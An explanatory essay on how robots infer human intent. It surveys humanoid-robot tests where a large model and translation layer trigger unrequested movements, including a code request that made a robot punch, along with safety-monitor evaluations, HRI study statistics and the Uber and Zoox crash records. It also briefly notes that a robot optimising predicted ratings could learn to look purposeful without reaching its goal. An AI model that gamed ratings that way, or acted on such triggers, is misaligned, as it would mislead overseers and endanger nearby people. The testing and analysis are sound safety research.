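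In November 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, reported tests of four such robots: the Unitree G1 and Go2, the AgiBot X2 and the Booster K1. They compare the intent that the user expressed (I_U), the intent that the large model understood (I_L) and the intent that the small model executed (I_S). When the robot works properly, all three are the same. By examining the responses of Unitree robots and reverse-engineering the translation layer, the researchers identified three kinds of mismatch:

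| Kind of mismatch | Intents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The large model is right, but the translation changes the meaning | I_U = I_L ≠ I_S | The user asks for some program code. The code contains the name of a movement, and the robot performs it |
| The large model misreads a remark as a request | I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S | The user mentions a place, and the robot walks forward |
| The large model adds a goal of its own | I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S | The user says something about music or a celebration, and the robot dances |

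In one case of mistranslation, a harmless request for code made the G1 throw a real punch. The large model had correctly treated the code as text, but the translation layer can rely on simple pattern matching, which doesn't distinguish a mentioned movement from an ordered one. A safety check on the large model's understanding of the request would have found nothing wrong, so a check also has to cover the command that reaches the motors. In the other two kinds of mismatch, the large model's output contains the unwanted action, and a check could compare that output with what the user said.

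Huang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the robot having to match an unlimited range of sentences to a small set of skills. The robot with two cups had a similar problem because it had to interpret every movement as a reach for one of them. A typical prompt for the commercial robots tells the large model to choose no action if an instruction is ambiguous, but the dancing robot shows that having this option doesn't ensure that the model will choose it.

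The researchers ran 133,400 tests in 44 settings, using a program that kept varying its sentences to find ones that triggered movements they didn't request. They confirmed such triggers for 94% of the G1's actions, and some triggers on the X2 worked every time. Because these figures combine the three kinds of mismatch and come from a deliberate search for failures, they show how much of a robot's repertoire someone can set off without asking for it, but not how often each mismatch would occur in ordinary conversation.

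### The knife and the hand

One possible safeguard is to have a separate model check each movement before the robot makes it. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models in this role. For each of 300 planned movements, each model received the current camera images, the robot's state and the commands for about the next second. It gave the probability of a hazard, and the researchers counted 50% or more as an alarm.

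In 21 of the questions, a simulated robot was about to cut a vegetable beside a person. The cut was the same in the dangerous and the safe questions, and only the position of the person's hands differed. In seven questions a hand was on the chopping board and the knife would touch it, and in the other 14 the hands were out of the way. The results, published in November 2026, were:

| Model | Dangerous cuts flagged (of 7) | Safe cuts flagged (of 14) |
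|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 14% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the ten models flagged every dangerous cut but also almost every safe one, so their perfect detection rates don't show that they could tell the two apart. Shan and colleagues conclude that these models reacted to the knife and not to where the hand was.

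GPT-6-Astra raised an alarm for every cut, so its alarms don't help distinguish dangerous cuts from safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm could never cut anything near a person. If one cut in 100 would touch a hand, the probability of danger after an alarm from GPT-6-Astra is still 1%. Gemini 4 Argon was the exception. It flagged all seven dangerous cuts and only two of the 14 safe ones, so its alarm is seven times as likely for a dangerous cut as for a safe one, and it raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 7%.

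Gemini 4 Argon's result is also uncertain. With only 14 safe questions, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 40%. The model did worse on a similar problem, in which a robot had to hang a mug on a rack without hitting a post. It flagged 86% of the dangerous attempts, but also 71% of the safe ones.

The other models may distinguish danger from safety better than their alarms suggest. With an alarm threshold of 50%, a model that gives a 95% chance of danger with the hand on the board and 60% with the hand away raises an alarm both times, even though its estimates differ. Over all 300 questions, Kimi K3 detected only 48% of the hazards at that threshold, but it gave a randomly chosen dangerous question a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one about 81% of the time. The models also received the planned movement as a list of joint angles, from which it is hard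 to work out where a blade will come down.

More information helped somewhat. Shan and colleagues gave three of the models predicted images of the outcome, a drawing of the gripper's path, the exact rules for what counted as a hazard, and a few worked examples. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements passed. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. In tests between 10 and 12 November 2026, GPT-6-Astra's score over all 300 questions rose from 72.5% to 81.0%. But with all this information the models typically took 21 to 48 seconds to answer, far too slow to stop a knife.

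Safe-Guard, a small network the researchers trained for this purpose, flagged all seven dangerous cuts and none of the safe ones, and it adds only 32 milliseconds to each decision. However, its training data included knives moving towards hands, so it had already trained on similar cases. On four tasks that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 77%, slightly higher than the 74% GPT-6-Astra reached with the extra information.

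### Better scores on reasoning about minds

Another approach is to make a general model better at reasoning about people. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others theory of mind. Researchers usually test language models for it with short stories and multiple-choice questions. In the classic example, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the ball.

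In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether better scores on such stories help the people who use a model. They used several methods to raise the story-test scores of two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the methods changed the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and two trained the model further.

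The researchers first used simulated conversations. When the simulated user wanted help with mathematics, physics, code or a document, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on one set of questions rose from 83.2% to at most 83.4%, and one kind of further training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in physics by 6.6 points. In simulated counselling, several GPT-4o variants made small but statistically significant gains. Further training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's counselling scores for safety and ethics.

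The researchers then recruited 100 people online. Each participant chose a problem they could relate to, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure, and discussed it for three rounds with variants of one of the two models. In every round they ranked the variants' replies without knowing which variant had written each one, and the conversation continued from their top-ranked reply. Gong and colleagues found that the improvements were often too subtle for people to notice, so variants with higher test scores did not give people a clearly better experience.

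This design could have missed some benefits. All the variants replied to the same conversation, which continued with the winning reply from each round, so the test was unlikely to detect a variant gradually building up a better understanding of the person. The participants also discussed only personal problems, so the finding that reasoning about minds doesn't help with practical tasks comes entirely from simulations.

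The study's criticism of the story tests applies to robots too. In those tests the model observes a situation and answers one question about it, whereas a robot, like a chat assistant, takes part in the situation and changes it. A robot whose model correctly predicts where Sally will look may still start dusting before a person has cleared the shelf.

The finding that people barely noticed the gains is harder to apply to robots. Someone who chats with an assistant states their problem in words, while a robot often has to infer what a person is doing from posture and timing, so it may gain more from reasoning well about people. Zhou and colleagues' expert program did twice as well when it was given information about the person, although it did not have to infer that information. People's impressions are also a poor measure of a robot's safety, because a worker may not notice when a robot avoids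 their arm. A comparable test would use two robots that differ only in how well they reason about people, count collisions and premature movements, and ask participants which robot they preferred.

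## Studies with participants: design, measures and reliability

To compare two robots that differ only in how well they reason about people, researchers have to decide who works with which robot, what to measure and how many people to recruit. Suppose the robots help people clear cups from a table. The first robot infers from a person's first movement which cup they will take, and reaches for a different one. The second waits until the person has taken a cup. The hypothesis is that people clear the table sooner with the first robot.

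In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, a guide for roboticists with no training in experiments, Hoffman and Zhao (2020) advise researchers to check that every hypothesis names a comparison and that the comparison is fair. In this example, the comparison isn't quite fair because the first robot also starts moving earlier, so it could outperform the second even if its inferences were useless. Adding a third robot that starts equally early but picks a cup at random would separate the effect of the inferences from the effect of the early start.

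Hoffman and Zhao also describe a flawed evaluation in which a roboticist shows five students a video of a robot walking beside someone, and four say they would trust it. The students may be trying to please the roboticist, watching a video is not the same as walking with a robot, and there is no second robot to compare. Five people are also too few, because four out of five is compatible with anything from about 28% to 99% of students trusting the robot.

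### Who meets which robot

In a between-participants design, each person meets only one of the robots, and the researchers compare the groups. They have to assign people at random, because if the morning volunteers get one robot and the afternoon volunteers get the other, tiredness could explain any difference between the groups.

In a within-participants design, each person works with both robots. How quick a person is affects both of their results, so it largely cancels when the researchers compare the two, and the study needs fewer people. The design's weakness is that the order can affect the results, because people get used to robots, learn the task and become tired or bored. If everyone is ten seconds faster on the second attempt and everyone meets the waiting robot first, the other robot will seem ten seconds faster even if the two are identical.

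The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants, chosen at random, meet the robots in the opposite order. The ten seconds then help each robot equally and cancel out in the average. Counterbalancing works less well when meeting one robot changes how people treat the other. For example, someone who has just worked with a robot that keeps out of their way may reach more boldly in front of the next one. People do adapt to the robots they work with, as the Overcooked players did when they moved out of the way, so a study of adaptation may need separate groups, even though this requires more participants.

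The experimenter can also affect the result, for example by smiling when the new robot appears. Hoffman and Zhao suggest that whoever runs the session should not know which robot is which, or should hand over to a colleague who doesn't. They also recommend a manipulation check, which tests whether the robots differed in the intended way. In the cup study, researchers would check that the first robot guessed the next cup correctly more often than chance. If it didn't, finding no difference between the robots would not show whether good guesses help.

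### The hidden operator

Researchers can use a Wizard-of-Oz trial to study how people would respond to an ability that no robot has yet. A hidden operator supplies the ability while participants believe the robot is acting on its own. For the cup study, an operator in the next room could watch the person through a camera and choose the robot's next cup.

A study in which a human operator controls the robot can show whether people would benefit from a robot that interprets them accurately, but not that a robot could do so, because the operator brings a human understanding of posture, gaze and context. The operator also makes different mistakes from a machine. For example, a person watching the camera feed would rarely mistake someone steadying themselves on the table for someone reaching for a cup. Restricting the operator to the robot's sensor data and a fixed set of rules makes the trial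 more realistic, and a record of every intervention lets readers judge how much of the behaviour was human.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and described Wizard-of-Oz trials as still prevalent, partly because they protect a study from the model's unreliability. In one study, an experimenter approved the model's replies before the robot spoke them. This is a sensible precaution with vulnerable participants, but the study can then miss misunderstandings that would occur without an experimenter.

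The examples that Wang and colleagues cite for each method give a minimum for how many of the 86 studies used it:

| Method | Studies cited as examples |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 19 |
| Interviews | 15 |
| Technical tests, such as response delay or the accuracy of generated code | 14 |
| Deployments in homes, schools, care centres and other everyday settings | 12 |
| Laboratory experiments | 9 |
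| Wizard-of-Oz trials | 6 |

One study can appear in several rows. The true totals are probably higher, especially for laboratory experiments, which the review calls a cornerstone of the field. The examples still show that researchers often rely on what people say about a robot.

### What to count and what to ask

Some measures don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the task succeeded, how long it took, how long the robot took to respond and how often the person had to intervene. These figures are easy to compare but can be hard to interpret. A person may intervene less because the robot needs less help, because they haven't noticed its mistakes or because they have given up on it. Similarly, Hoffman and Zhao point out that someone may stand close to a robot because they feel safe or because they are curious.

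Researchers use questionnaires to measure states they cannot observe directly. Many of the studies in Wang and colleagues' review used the Godspeed questionnaire, in which participants rate, among other things, a robot's likeability, its intelligence and how safe they feel near it. NASA-TLX, also common, measures how demanding participants found the task. To measure trust, researchers may ask participants how reliable or competent the robot seemed, or watch what participants do, such as whether they let a robot into a secure building.

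A scale usually consists of several questions about one thing, because a single answer depends heavily on its wording. The questions should agree with one another, and the usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k questions with an average correlation of r,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Four questions with an average correlation of 0.67 give an alpha of 0.89. Many researchers ask for at least 0.70 before they average the answers into one score. But a long questionnaire can reach 0.70 even when its questions are only weakly related. At an average correlation of 0.3, three questions have an alpha of 0.56 and ten have an alpha of 0.81.

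A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. People would answer four rewordings of "I like this robot" almost identically, but the four items would be a poor measure of trust. To validate a trust scale, researchers have to show that its scores predict whether people rely on the robot when something is at stake, and that those scores can differ from how much people like the robot. They should also check that people with different backgrounds understand the questions the same way.

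*Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of six years of conference papers, the vast majority of which used their own scales. The reviewers could not find the wording of most of these scales. If two studies of "trust" asked different questions and one set of questions is lost, readers cannot tell whether the results conflict.

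### An apology without a diagnosis

Even a valid trust scale doesn't measure whether the robot understood the person. Participants see what the robot does, not what it inferred. A robot that identifies the right cup and then drops it looks as if it misunderstood, while one that picks at random will sometimes choose the right cup and appear to have understood. Participants' ratings may also be influenced by what the robot says about itself.

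In an experiment with 54 people, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had each participant solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding the piece. After each failure it responded in one of three ways, and every participant met all three:

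- It continued as if nothing had happened.
- It said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.
- It named the mistake and apologised, and it corrected the mistake if there was anything to correct.

Participants rated their trust on four questions and the robot's intelligence on three. When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, trust was significantly higher after both the vague apology and the full explanation than after silence, with no significant difference between the two responses. When the robot froze, neither response made a reliable difference.

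The robot gave the same vague apology whatever had gone wrong, without saying what the problem was or fixing it. The apology may still have been useful, because several participants said that silence left them unsure whether to step in. But a robot could earn the same trust by playing a recording after every awkward pause. The ratings therefore don't measure how much information the robot had about its own failure or about what the person wanted.

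The researchers had also told participants that the robot was autonomous and could detect some of its own mistakes, but its failures and responses were scripted, and an experimenter in the next room monitored it and controlled which piece it placed and when. The researchers' description of the robot may have made its apology more convincing than it would be from an unfamiliar robot.

People can trust a robot too much. If a robot misplaces one piece in four, a person who trusts it completely will stop checking its work. Researchers studying safety should compare trust with the robot's actual reliability and treat a rise in trust after an unrepaired failure as a possible problem.

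### Predicting what people think of the robot

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so some researchers train a model to predict the ratings. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, used 2,964 ratings from 60 people who followed a robot guide through a warehouse in virtual reality. The simulation paused at random moments so that participants could rate how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. The second rating concerns the robot's intentions as the person saw them, so it measures how well the person understood the robot, not how well the robot understood the person.

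The model uses eight seconds of the robot's movement to predict whether a rating will be high. Its inputs are whether the robot is approaching the goal, whether it is turning towards the goal and how much it turns in total. For people whose data was not used in training, the model classified 84% of competence ratings and 79% of intention ratings correctly, slightly more than the best earlier model (81% and 76%).

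Diehl and colleagues call the model causal because it specifies which variables influence which others. An ordinary predictor might learn that people who stand near the robot rate it highly, but moving someone closer may not improve their opinion of it. The researchers drew the network of causes by hand because they had too little data to learn it. Their conclusions depend on that network being correct, and it leaves out walls and other pedestrians.

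When the model predicts a low rating, it searches for the smallest change in movement that should produce a high one. The researchers tested these changes with 80 people online, who watched overhead videos and guessed how competent the follower would find the robot. In ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 on a five-point scale. The researchers describe this as an 83% improvement, but the percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. If the five answers were numbered 0 to 4, the average would rise from 0.96 to 2.59, or 170%. The rise in points is a clearer measure because it is 1.6 on either scale, out of a possible rise of about 3.

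The videos in the second study combined the new robot's movements with those of the original follower, so nobody actually followed the new robot, and a gap sometimes opened when it moved faster. In one of the 20 scenes that the two groups of raters saw, the model's suggestion turned the robot towards a wall instead of around it. The model had correctly learned that people think well of a robot that heads for its goal. But a robot that maximised this prediction could learn to look purposeful without reaching its goal or keeping its follower with it. The feeding robot whose learned reward rose as the spoon passed behind the patient's head posed the same risk.

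Researchers can measure understanding more directly. In the cup study, they could ask people to write down privately which cup they want before each turn, then compare the note with the robot's inference. Writing the note may make people behave more consistently than usual, because they have committed to a cup. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing a few turns with and without notes.

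### Scoring a learned preference

Researchers can score a robot's learned reward function in several ways, and which learning method does best can depend on the measure they choose. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) distinguish measures that compare the learned reward weights with the true ones from measures of how good the resulting behaviour is. Both kinds require the true weights, so researchers use them mainly with simulated people.

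In one of their examples, a small vehicle chooses a path, and its simulated user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Two learning methods might produce estimates A and B:

| Estimate | Weights for short and smooth | Similarity to the true weights | Reward lost in task 1 | Reward lost in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
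| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, where 1 is a perfect match. A and B tie on this score. However, A clearly loses less reward than B in the first task, and B loses none in the second, where the vehicle has a different destination. A researcher who tested only one of the tasks would recommend the wrong method for the other.

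This happens because the best path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A robot going round an obstacle may take the same path for a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side after a tiny change. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any similarity below 1, however close, the lost reward has no upper limit. They also prove that good behaviour in one task doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

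Those are worst cases. In simulations with random users and tasks, the average correlation between similarity and reward was only 0.41 to 0.45 in three settings: navigation, driving and an arm serving drinks. Reward in a training task predicted reward in a new task about as weakly for navigation (0.44) and driving (0.48), but much better for the arm (0.80). The problem is therefore common but not universal, and testing on several tasks is the obvious precaution.

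In studies with real people, researchers don't know the true weights. They can check how well the learned reward predicts the person's choices, but the feeding robot's reward passed that test too. A better study would also have the robot act on what it learned in a situation it was not trained on, then ask the person to choose between the result and a competing method's.

### How many people a study needs

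Even with the right measure, chance can make one group's average higher than the other's. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the robots had the same effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when the robots' effects do differ, and the conventional target is 80%.

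Power depends on the size of the effect, which researchers often express as d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of 0.75 points is d = 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

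where 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 from the 80% target. For d = 0.5 this gives 63. The exact calculation gives 64, because the study also has to estimate the standard deviation, so it takes 128 people in total. Halving the effect size quadruples the number.

Most studies of robots and people are far smaller. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, collected the sample sizes that earlier reviews had reported. The median study had 21 participants in a review of robots that look almost human, 22 in one of robots at work, 29 in one of children's trust in robots and 37 in one of personal space. If a study of that size splits its participants into two groups, it will usually miss a medium effect:

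| People in total | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 between two groups |
|---|---|
| 21 | 19% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 37 | 32% |
| 128 | 80% |

A within-participants design needs far fewer people, only 34 in total to detect a medium effect if the same person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5. A study with 37 participants could therefore be large enough or far too small, depending on its design. Assuming a medium effect may also be optimistic. Leichtmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.21 across a century of social psychology, which corresponds to a d of about 0.43. Detecting an effect of that size in a between-participants design would take about 86 people per group.

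Several studies of feature teaching and robot corrections had only 10 or 12 participants. A study in which 12 people each try both robots has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The significant improvements in those studies can still be real, since some of the effects were large, but the findings of no difference are much weaker evidence. For example, 12 people didn't feel better understood by a robot that ignored pushes it couldn't explain, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement.

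Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 15 people per group, the difference has to be at least 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result overstates it by half or more. Researchers who use that published figure to plan the next study will recruit too few people.

Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are right. Tests of the 80 wrong ideas will produce about four significant results by chance. At 80% power, tests of the 20 right ideas will produce 16, so a fifth of all the significant results are false. At 26% power, they will produce about five, so over 40% are false.

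### Five chances to be wrong

A typical study asks about trust, safety, intelligence, likeability and workload. If the robots don't differ at all, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

Answers to different questions usually correlate, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but it stays above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each of five tests needs p < 0.01. Researchers can instead name one main measure before they start and treat the others as exploratory.

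In the puzzle study, besides the robot's apologies, Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether people mind a mixture of different failures more than the same failure three times. They report in the abstract that repeating the same failure led to smaller drops in trust and perceived intelligence. But the overall difference between the two sequences was not significant for trust (p = 0.36) or intelligence (p = 0.23). Of four follow-up comparisons, two for each rating, only the one for intelligence after the second failure was significant, with p just under 0.05, and the difference had disappeared by the third failure.

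With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. The groups were also small and uneven (18 and 36 people), so a simple comparison had only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium effect. The claim about mixed failures may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it. The evidence about apologies is much stronger, because each participant experienced all three responses and the differences in trust compared with silence had p-values below 0.001.

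Researchers can also mislead themselves by adding participants until a result becomes significant, or by inventing a hypothesis to fit a surprising result. To guard against both, they can preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size and planned tests before collecting data. Readers can then see which analyses the researchers added later.

### When researchers repeat a study

The direct way to check whether a result is reliable is to repeat the study. Leichtmann and colleagues describe how Ullman and colleagues doubted one of their own findings because it came from only 42 people. They repeated the study with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the original robot, and with 396 people online. None of the three studies reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

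The failure of the version with 200 people is the most informative, because the new robot or the online format could explain the other two failures.

Strait and colleagues ran the same experiment in three countries, with 47 people in Germany, 51 in the United States and 72 in Mexico. They tested the joint Simon effect, a finding from psychology that sharing a task with a partner makes people respond faster to signals on their own side. The teams reproduced the effect with a robot as the partner. They also had a hypothesis about how people perceived the robot, but two of the three sites lost the data needed to test it.

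Two further replications in the review failed. One had 107 participants and tested whether people give a robot more flattering answers about itself, as an earlier study had found with computers. The other replaced a physical robot with one in virtual reality and had only 38 participants, too few to show much either way. There are too few cases to estimate what share of the field's findings would replicate, but they show that a published result from a few dozen people can disappear in a larger sample.

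Repeating a study with a robot is harder than repeating a questionnaire. The robot may be an expensive prototype that only one laboratory owns, and its software may no longer run. Published reports also often omit details needed to repeat the study. Bagchi and colleagues mention a review in which only 26 of 121 relevant studies could be used. As part of an IEEE standards project, they drafted a standard form for researchers to justify their sample size, report any changes to existing scales and state whether the robot was autonomous or had a hidden operator.

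The 2025 IEEE RO-MAN workshop *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* developed a proposal called Many Robots. Laboratories in different places would repeat important experiments together, with real robots and broader samples, as the Many Labs projects did in psychology. The organisers needed to settle which studies to repeat, which robots to use, how to get many sites to take part and how to persuade the original researchers to cooperate. In 2025 they were working on the first question. They wanted the community to choose studies for what researchers would learn from repeating them, because earlier projects in other fields had been criticised for picking studies that were famous or easy to run.

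### Does every study need 64 people per group?

Hoffman and Zhao wrote their guide to raise standards. Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, welcomes it for training students but argues that its standards would rule out much of the research robotics most needs. Many workplaces don't have 128 employees, a school class has 20 to 30 children, and a care unit has a limited number of residents. In a shopping centre, so many other things vary that a study might need hundreds of recorded encounters.

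Laboratories can find enough volunteers, but the volunteers tend to be students and staff interested in technology. They know they are safe, and their only task is to interact with the robot. A nurse who meets the same robot while hurrying down a corridor may behave quite differently.

Such experiments usually vary one signal, such as a gesture, and compare average ratings to measure its effect. Fischer's deeper objection is that this comparison can't detect how people in conversation settle together what a signal means. For example, "Sit down!" can be an order or an invitation. The reply "thank you" treats it as an invitation, and the speaker can then accept or correct that interpretation. The paper's title compares such experiments to finding a protein that stops a virus in a dish without checking what it does to the patient.

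Fischer is right about the practical problem of sample size, but 64 is not a fixed requirement. Hoffman and Zhao derive it from one assumed effect size and one design, and they recommend within-participants designs where possible. A study in which 25 people each try both robots has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. A school class could therefore be large enough for a useful comparison, although children who watch one another don't give independent results. Hoffman and Zhao also suggest combining methods, for example testing an effect in the laboratory and then checking it in the field.

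Fischer also says replication shouldn't be the priority, because many results would change with the people, the task or the way researchers introduce the robot. This seems to me a reason to repeat studies more often. People might trust an apologetic robot in a puzzle game but not in a hospital, and repeating the study in both places would show this before a designer installs one in a hospital.

The objection about interaction is harder to answer with larger samples. More Overcooked scores, for example, would not have revealed the collisions between people and agents. Hoffman and Zhao accept that observation and interviews can provide deeper and more realistic knowledge than experiments, but their guide doesn't cover these methods. Fischer worries that reviewers will apply the guide's criteria to every paper anyway.

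The number of participants a study needs depends on what it claims. One recording of a robot blocking a nurse's way is enough to show that this can happen, and a close analysis of the recording may explain why. Showing that one robot is better than another on average takes more participants, and a small field study that makes such a claim deserves the same scepticism as a small laboratory study.

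Even a study of 128 people is too small to rule out rare dangers. If a robot completes n independent sessions without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. After 128 safe sessions, that limit is 2.3%, or one injury in every 43 sessions. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions without an injury, far more than any of these laboratories could run.

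## Accident investigations and recalls

No laboratory can run 30,000 sessions with a robot, but robotaxis drive far enough to encounter rare situations, and their serious failures are recorded in official documents. In the United States, these documents come mainly from two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and publishes its view of what caused them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and requires companies to file a recall report when they find a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often made before it files the report.

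### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from its left. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

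The software predicted an object's path by first labelling it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". The label determined the object's goal. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a record of its earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it ignored the history recorded up to then.

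| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crossed the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the new label had no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, because the new label had no history |
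| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that the woman would enter the car's lane. It then classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

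The car then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The car gave the operator no warning when the delay began. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, along with a plan to slow down gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### A goal missing from the list

Of the three things that a guess about intention depends on, the list of goals failed most clearly. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it would not have given the woman the goal of crossing even if it had labelled her correctly. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

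The representation failed too. A person crossing at a normal walking pace moves well over a metre sideways in a second, so even a short history of her positions would have shown that she was crossing the lanes rather than moving along one. The software had those positions but stopped using them each time it changed her label. It also predicted that unknown objects would stay still instead of representing uncertainty about their motion. A robot that tracked its confidence in its model might have slowed down when the labels kept changing.

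The missing goal did not surprise Uber. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk, a situation their training covered.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, and it was a little under 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before the crash. A correct prediction at that point would still have given it enough room to stop.

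At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. The faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph. The one-second delay therefore made the crash worse, but because of the earlier wrong predictions, there was already too little time to avoid it.

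After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. It also removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. Uber replayed the sensor data through the new version and told the NTSB that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself on a crash it had already studied, and the new version contained other changes.

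### The other causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

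The investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. They traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether they were watching the road. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Other contributing factors were that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

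The wrong prediction comes up in a finding that Uber did not adequately manage the known limitations of its software, not in the statement of probable cause. Someone who sorted accidents by official cause would therefore put this one under distracted driving and miss the prediction error.

### A car edging out of a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles and describes another car creeping out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopping. A robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep going, plan its path around that prediction and be unable to avoid a crash.

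A car like this, creeping at one metre per second, can stop within a few centimetres, or it can accelerate and be six metres further on two seconds later. Predicting its path therefore means inferring what its driver intends. Creeping is an ambiguous sign, because drivers edge forward both when they are about to pull out and when they want to see past a parked van. A robotaxi at 40 mph covers about 36 metres in the same two seconds.

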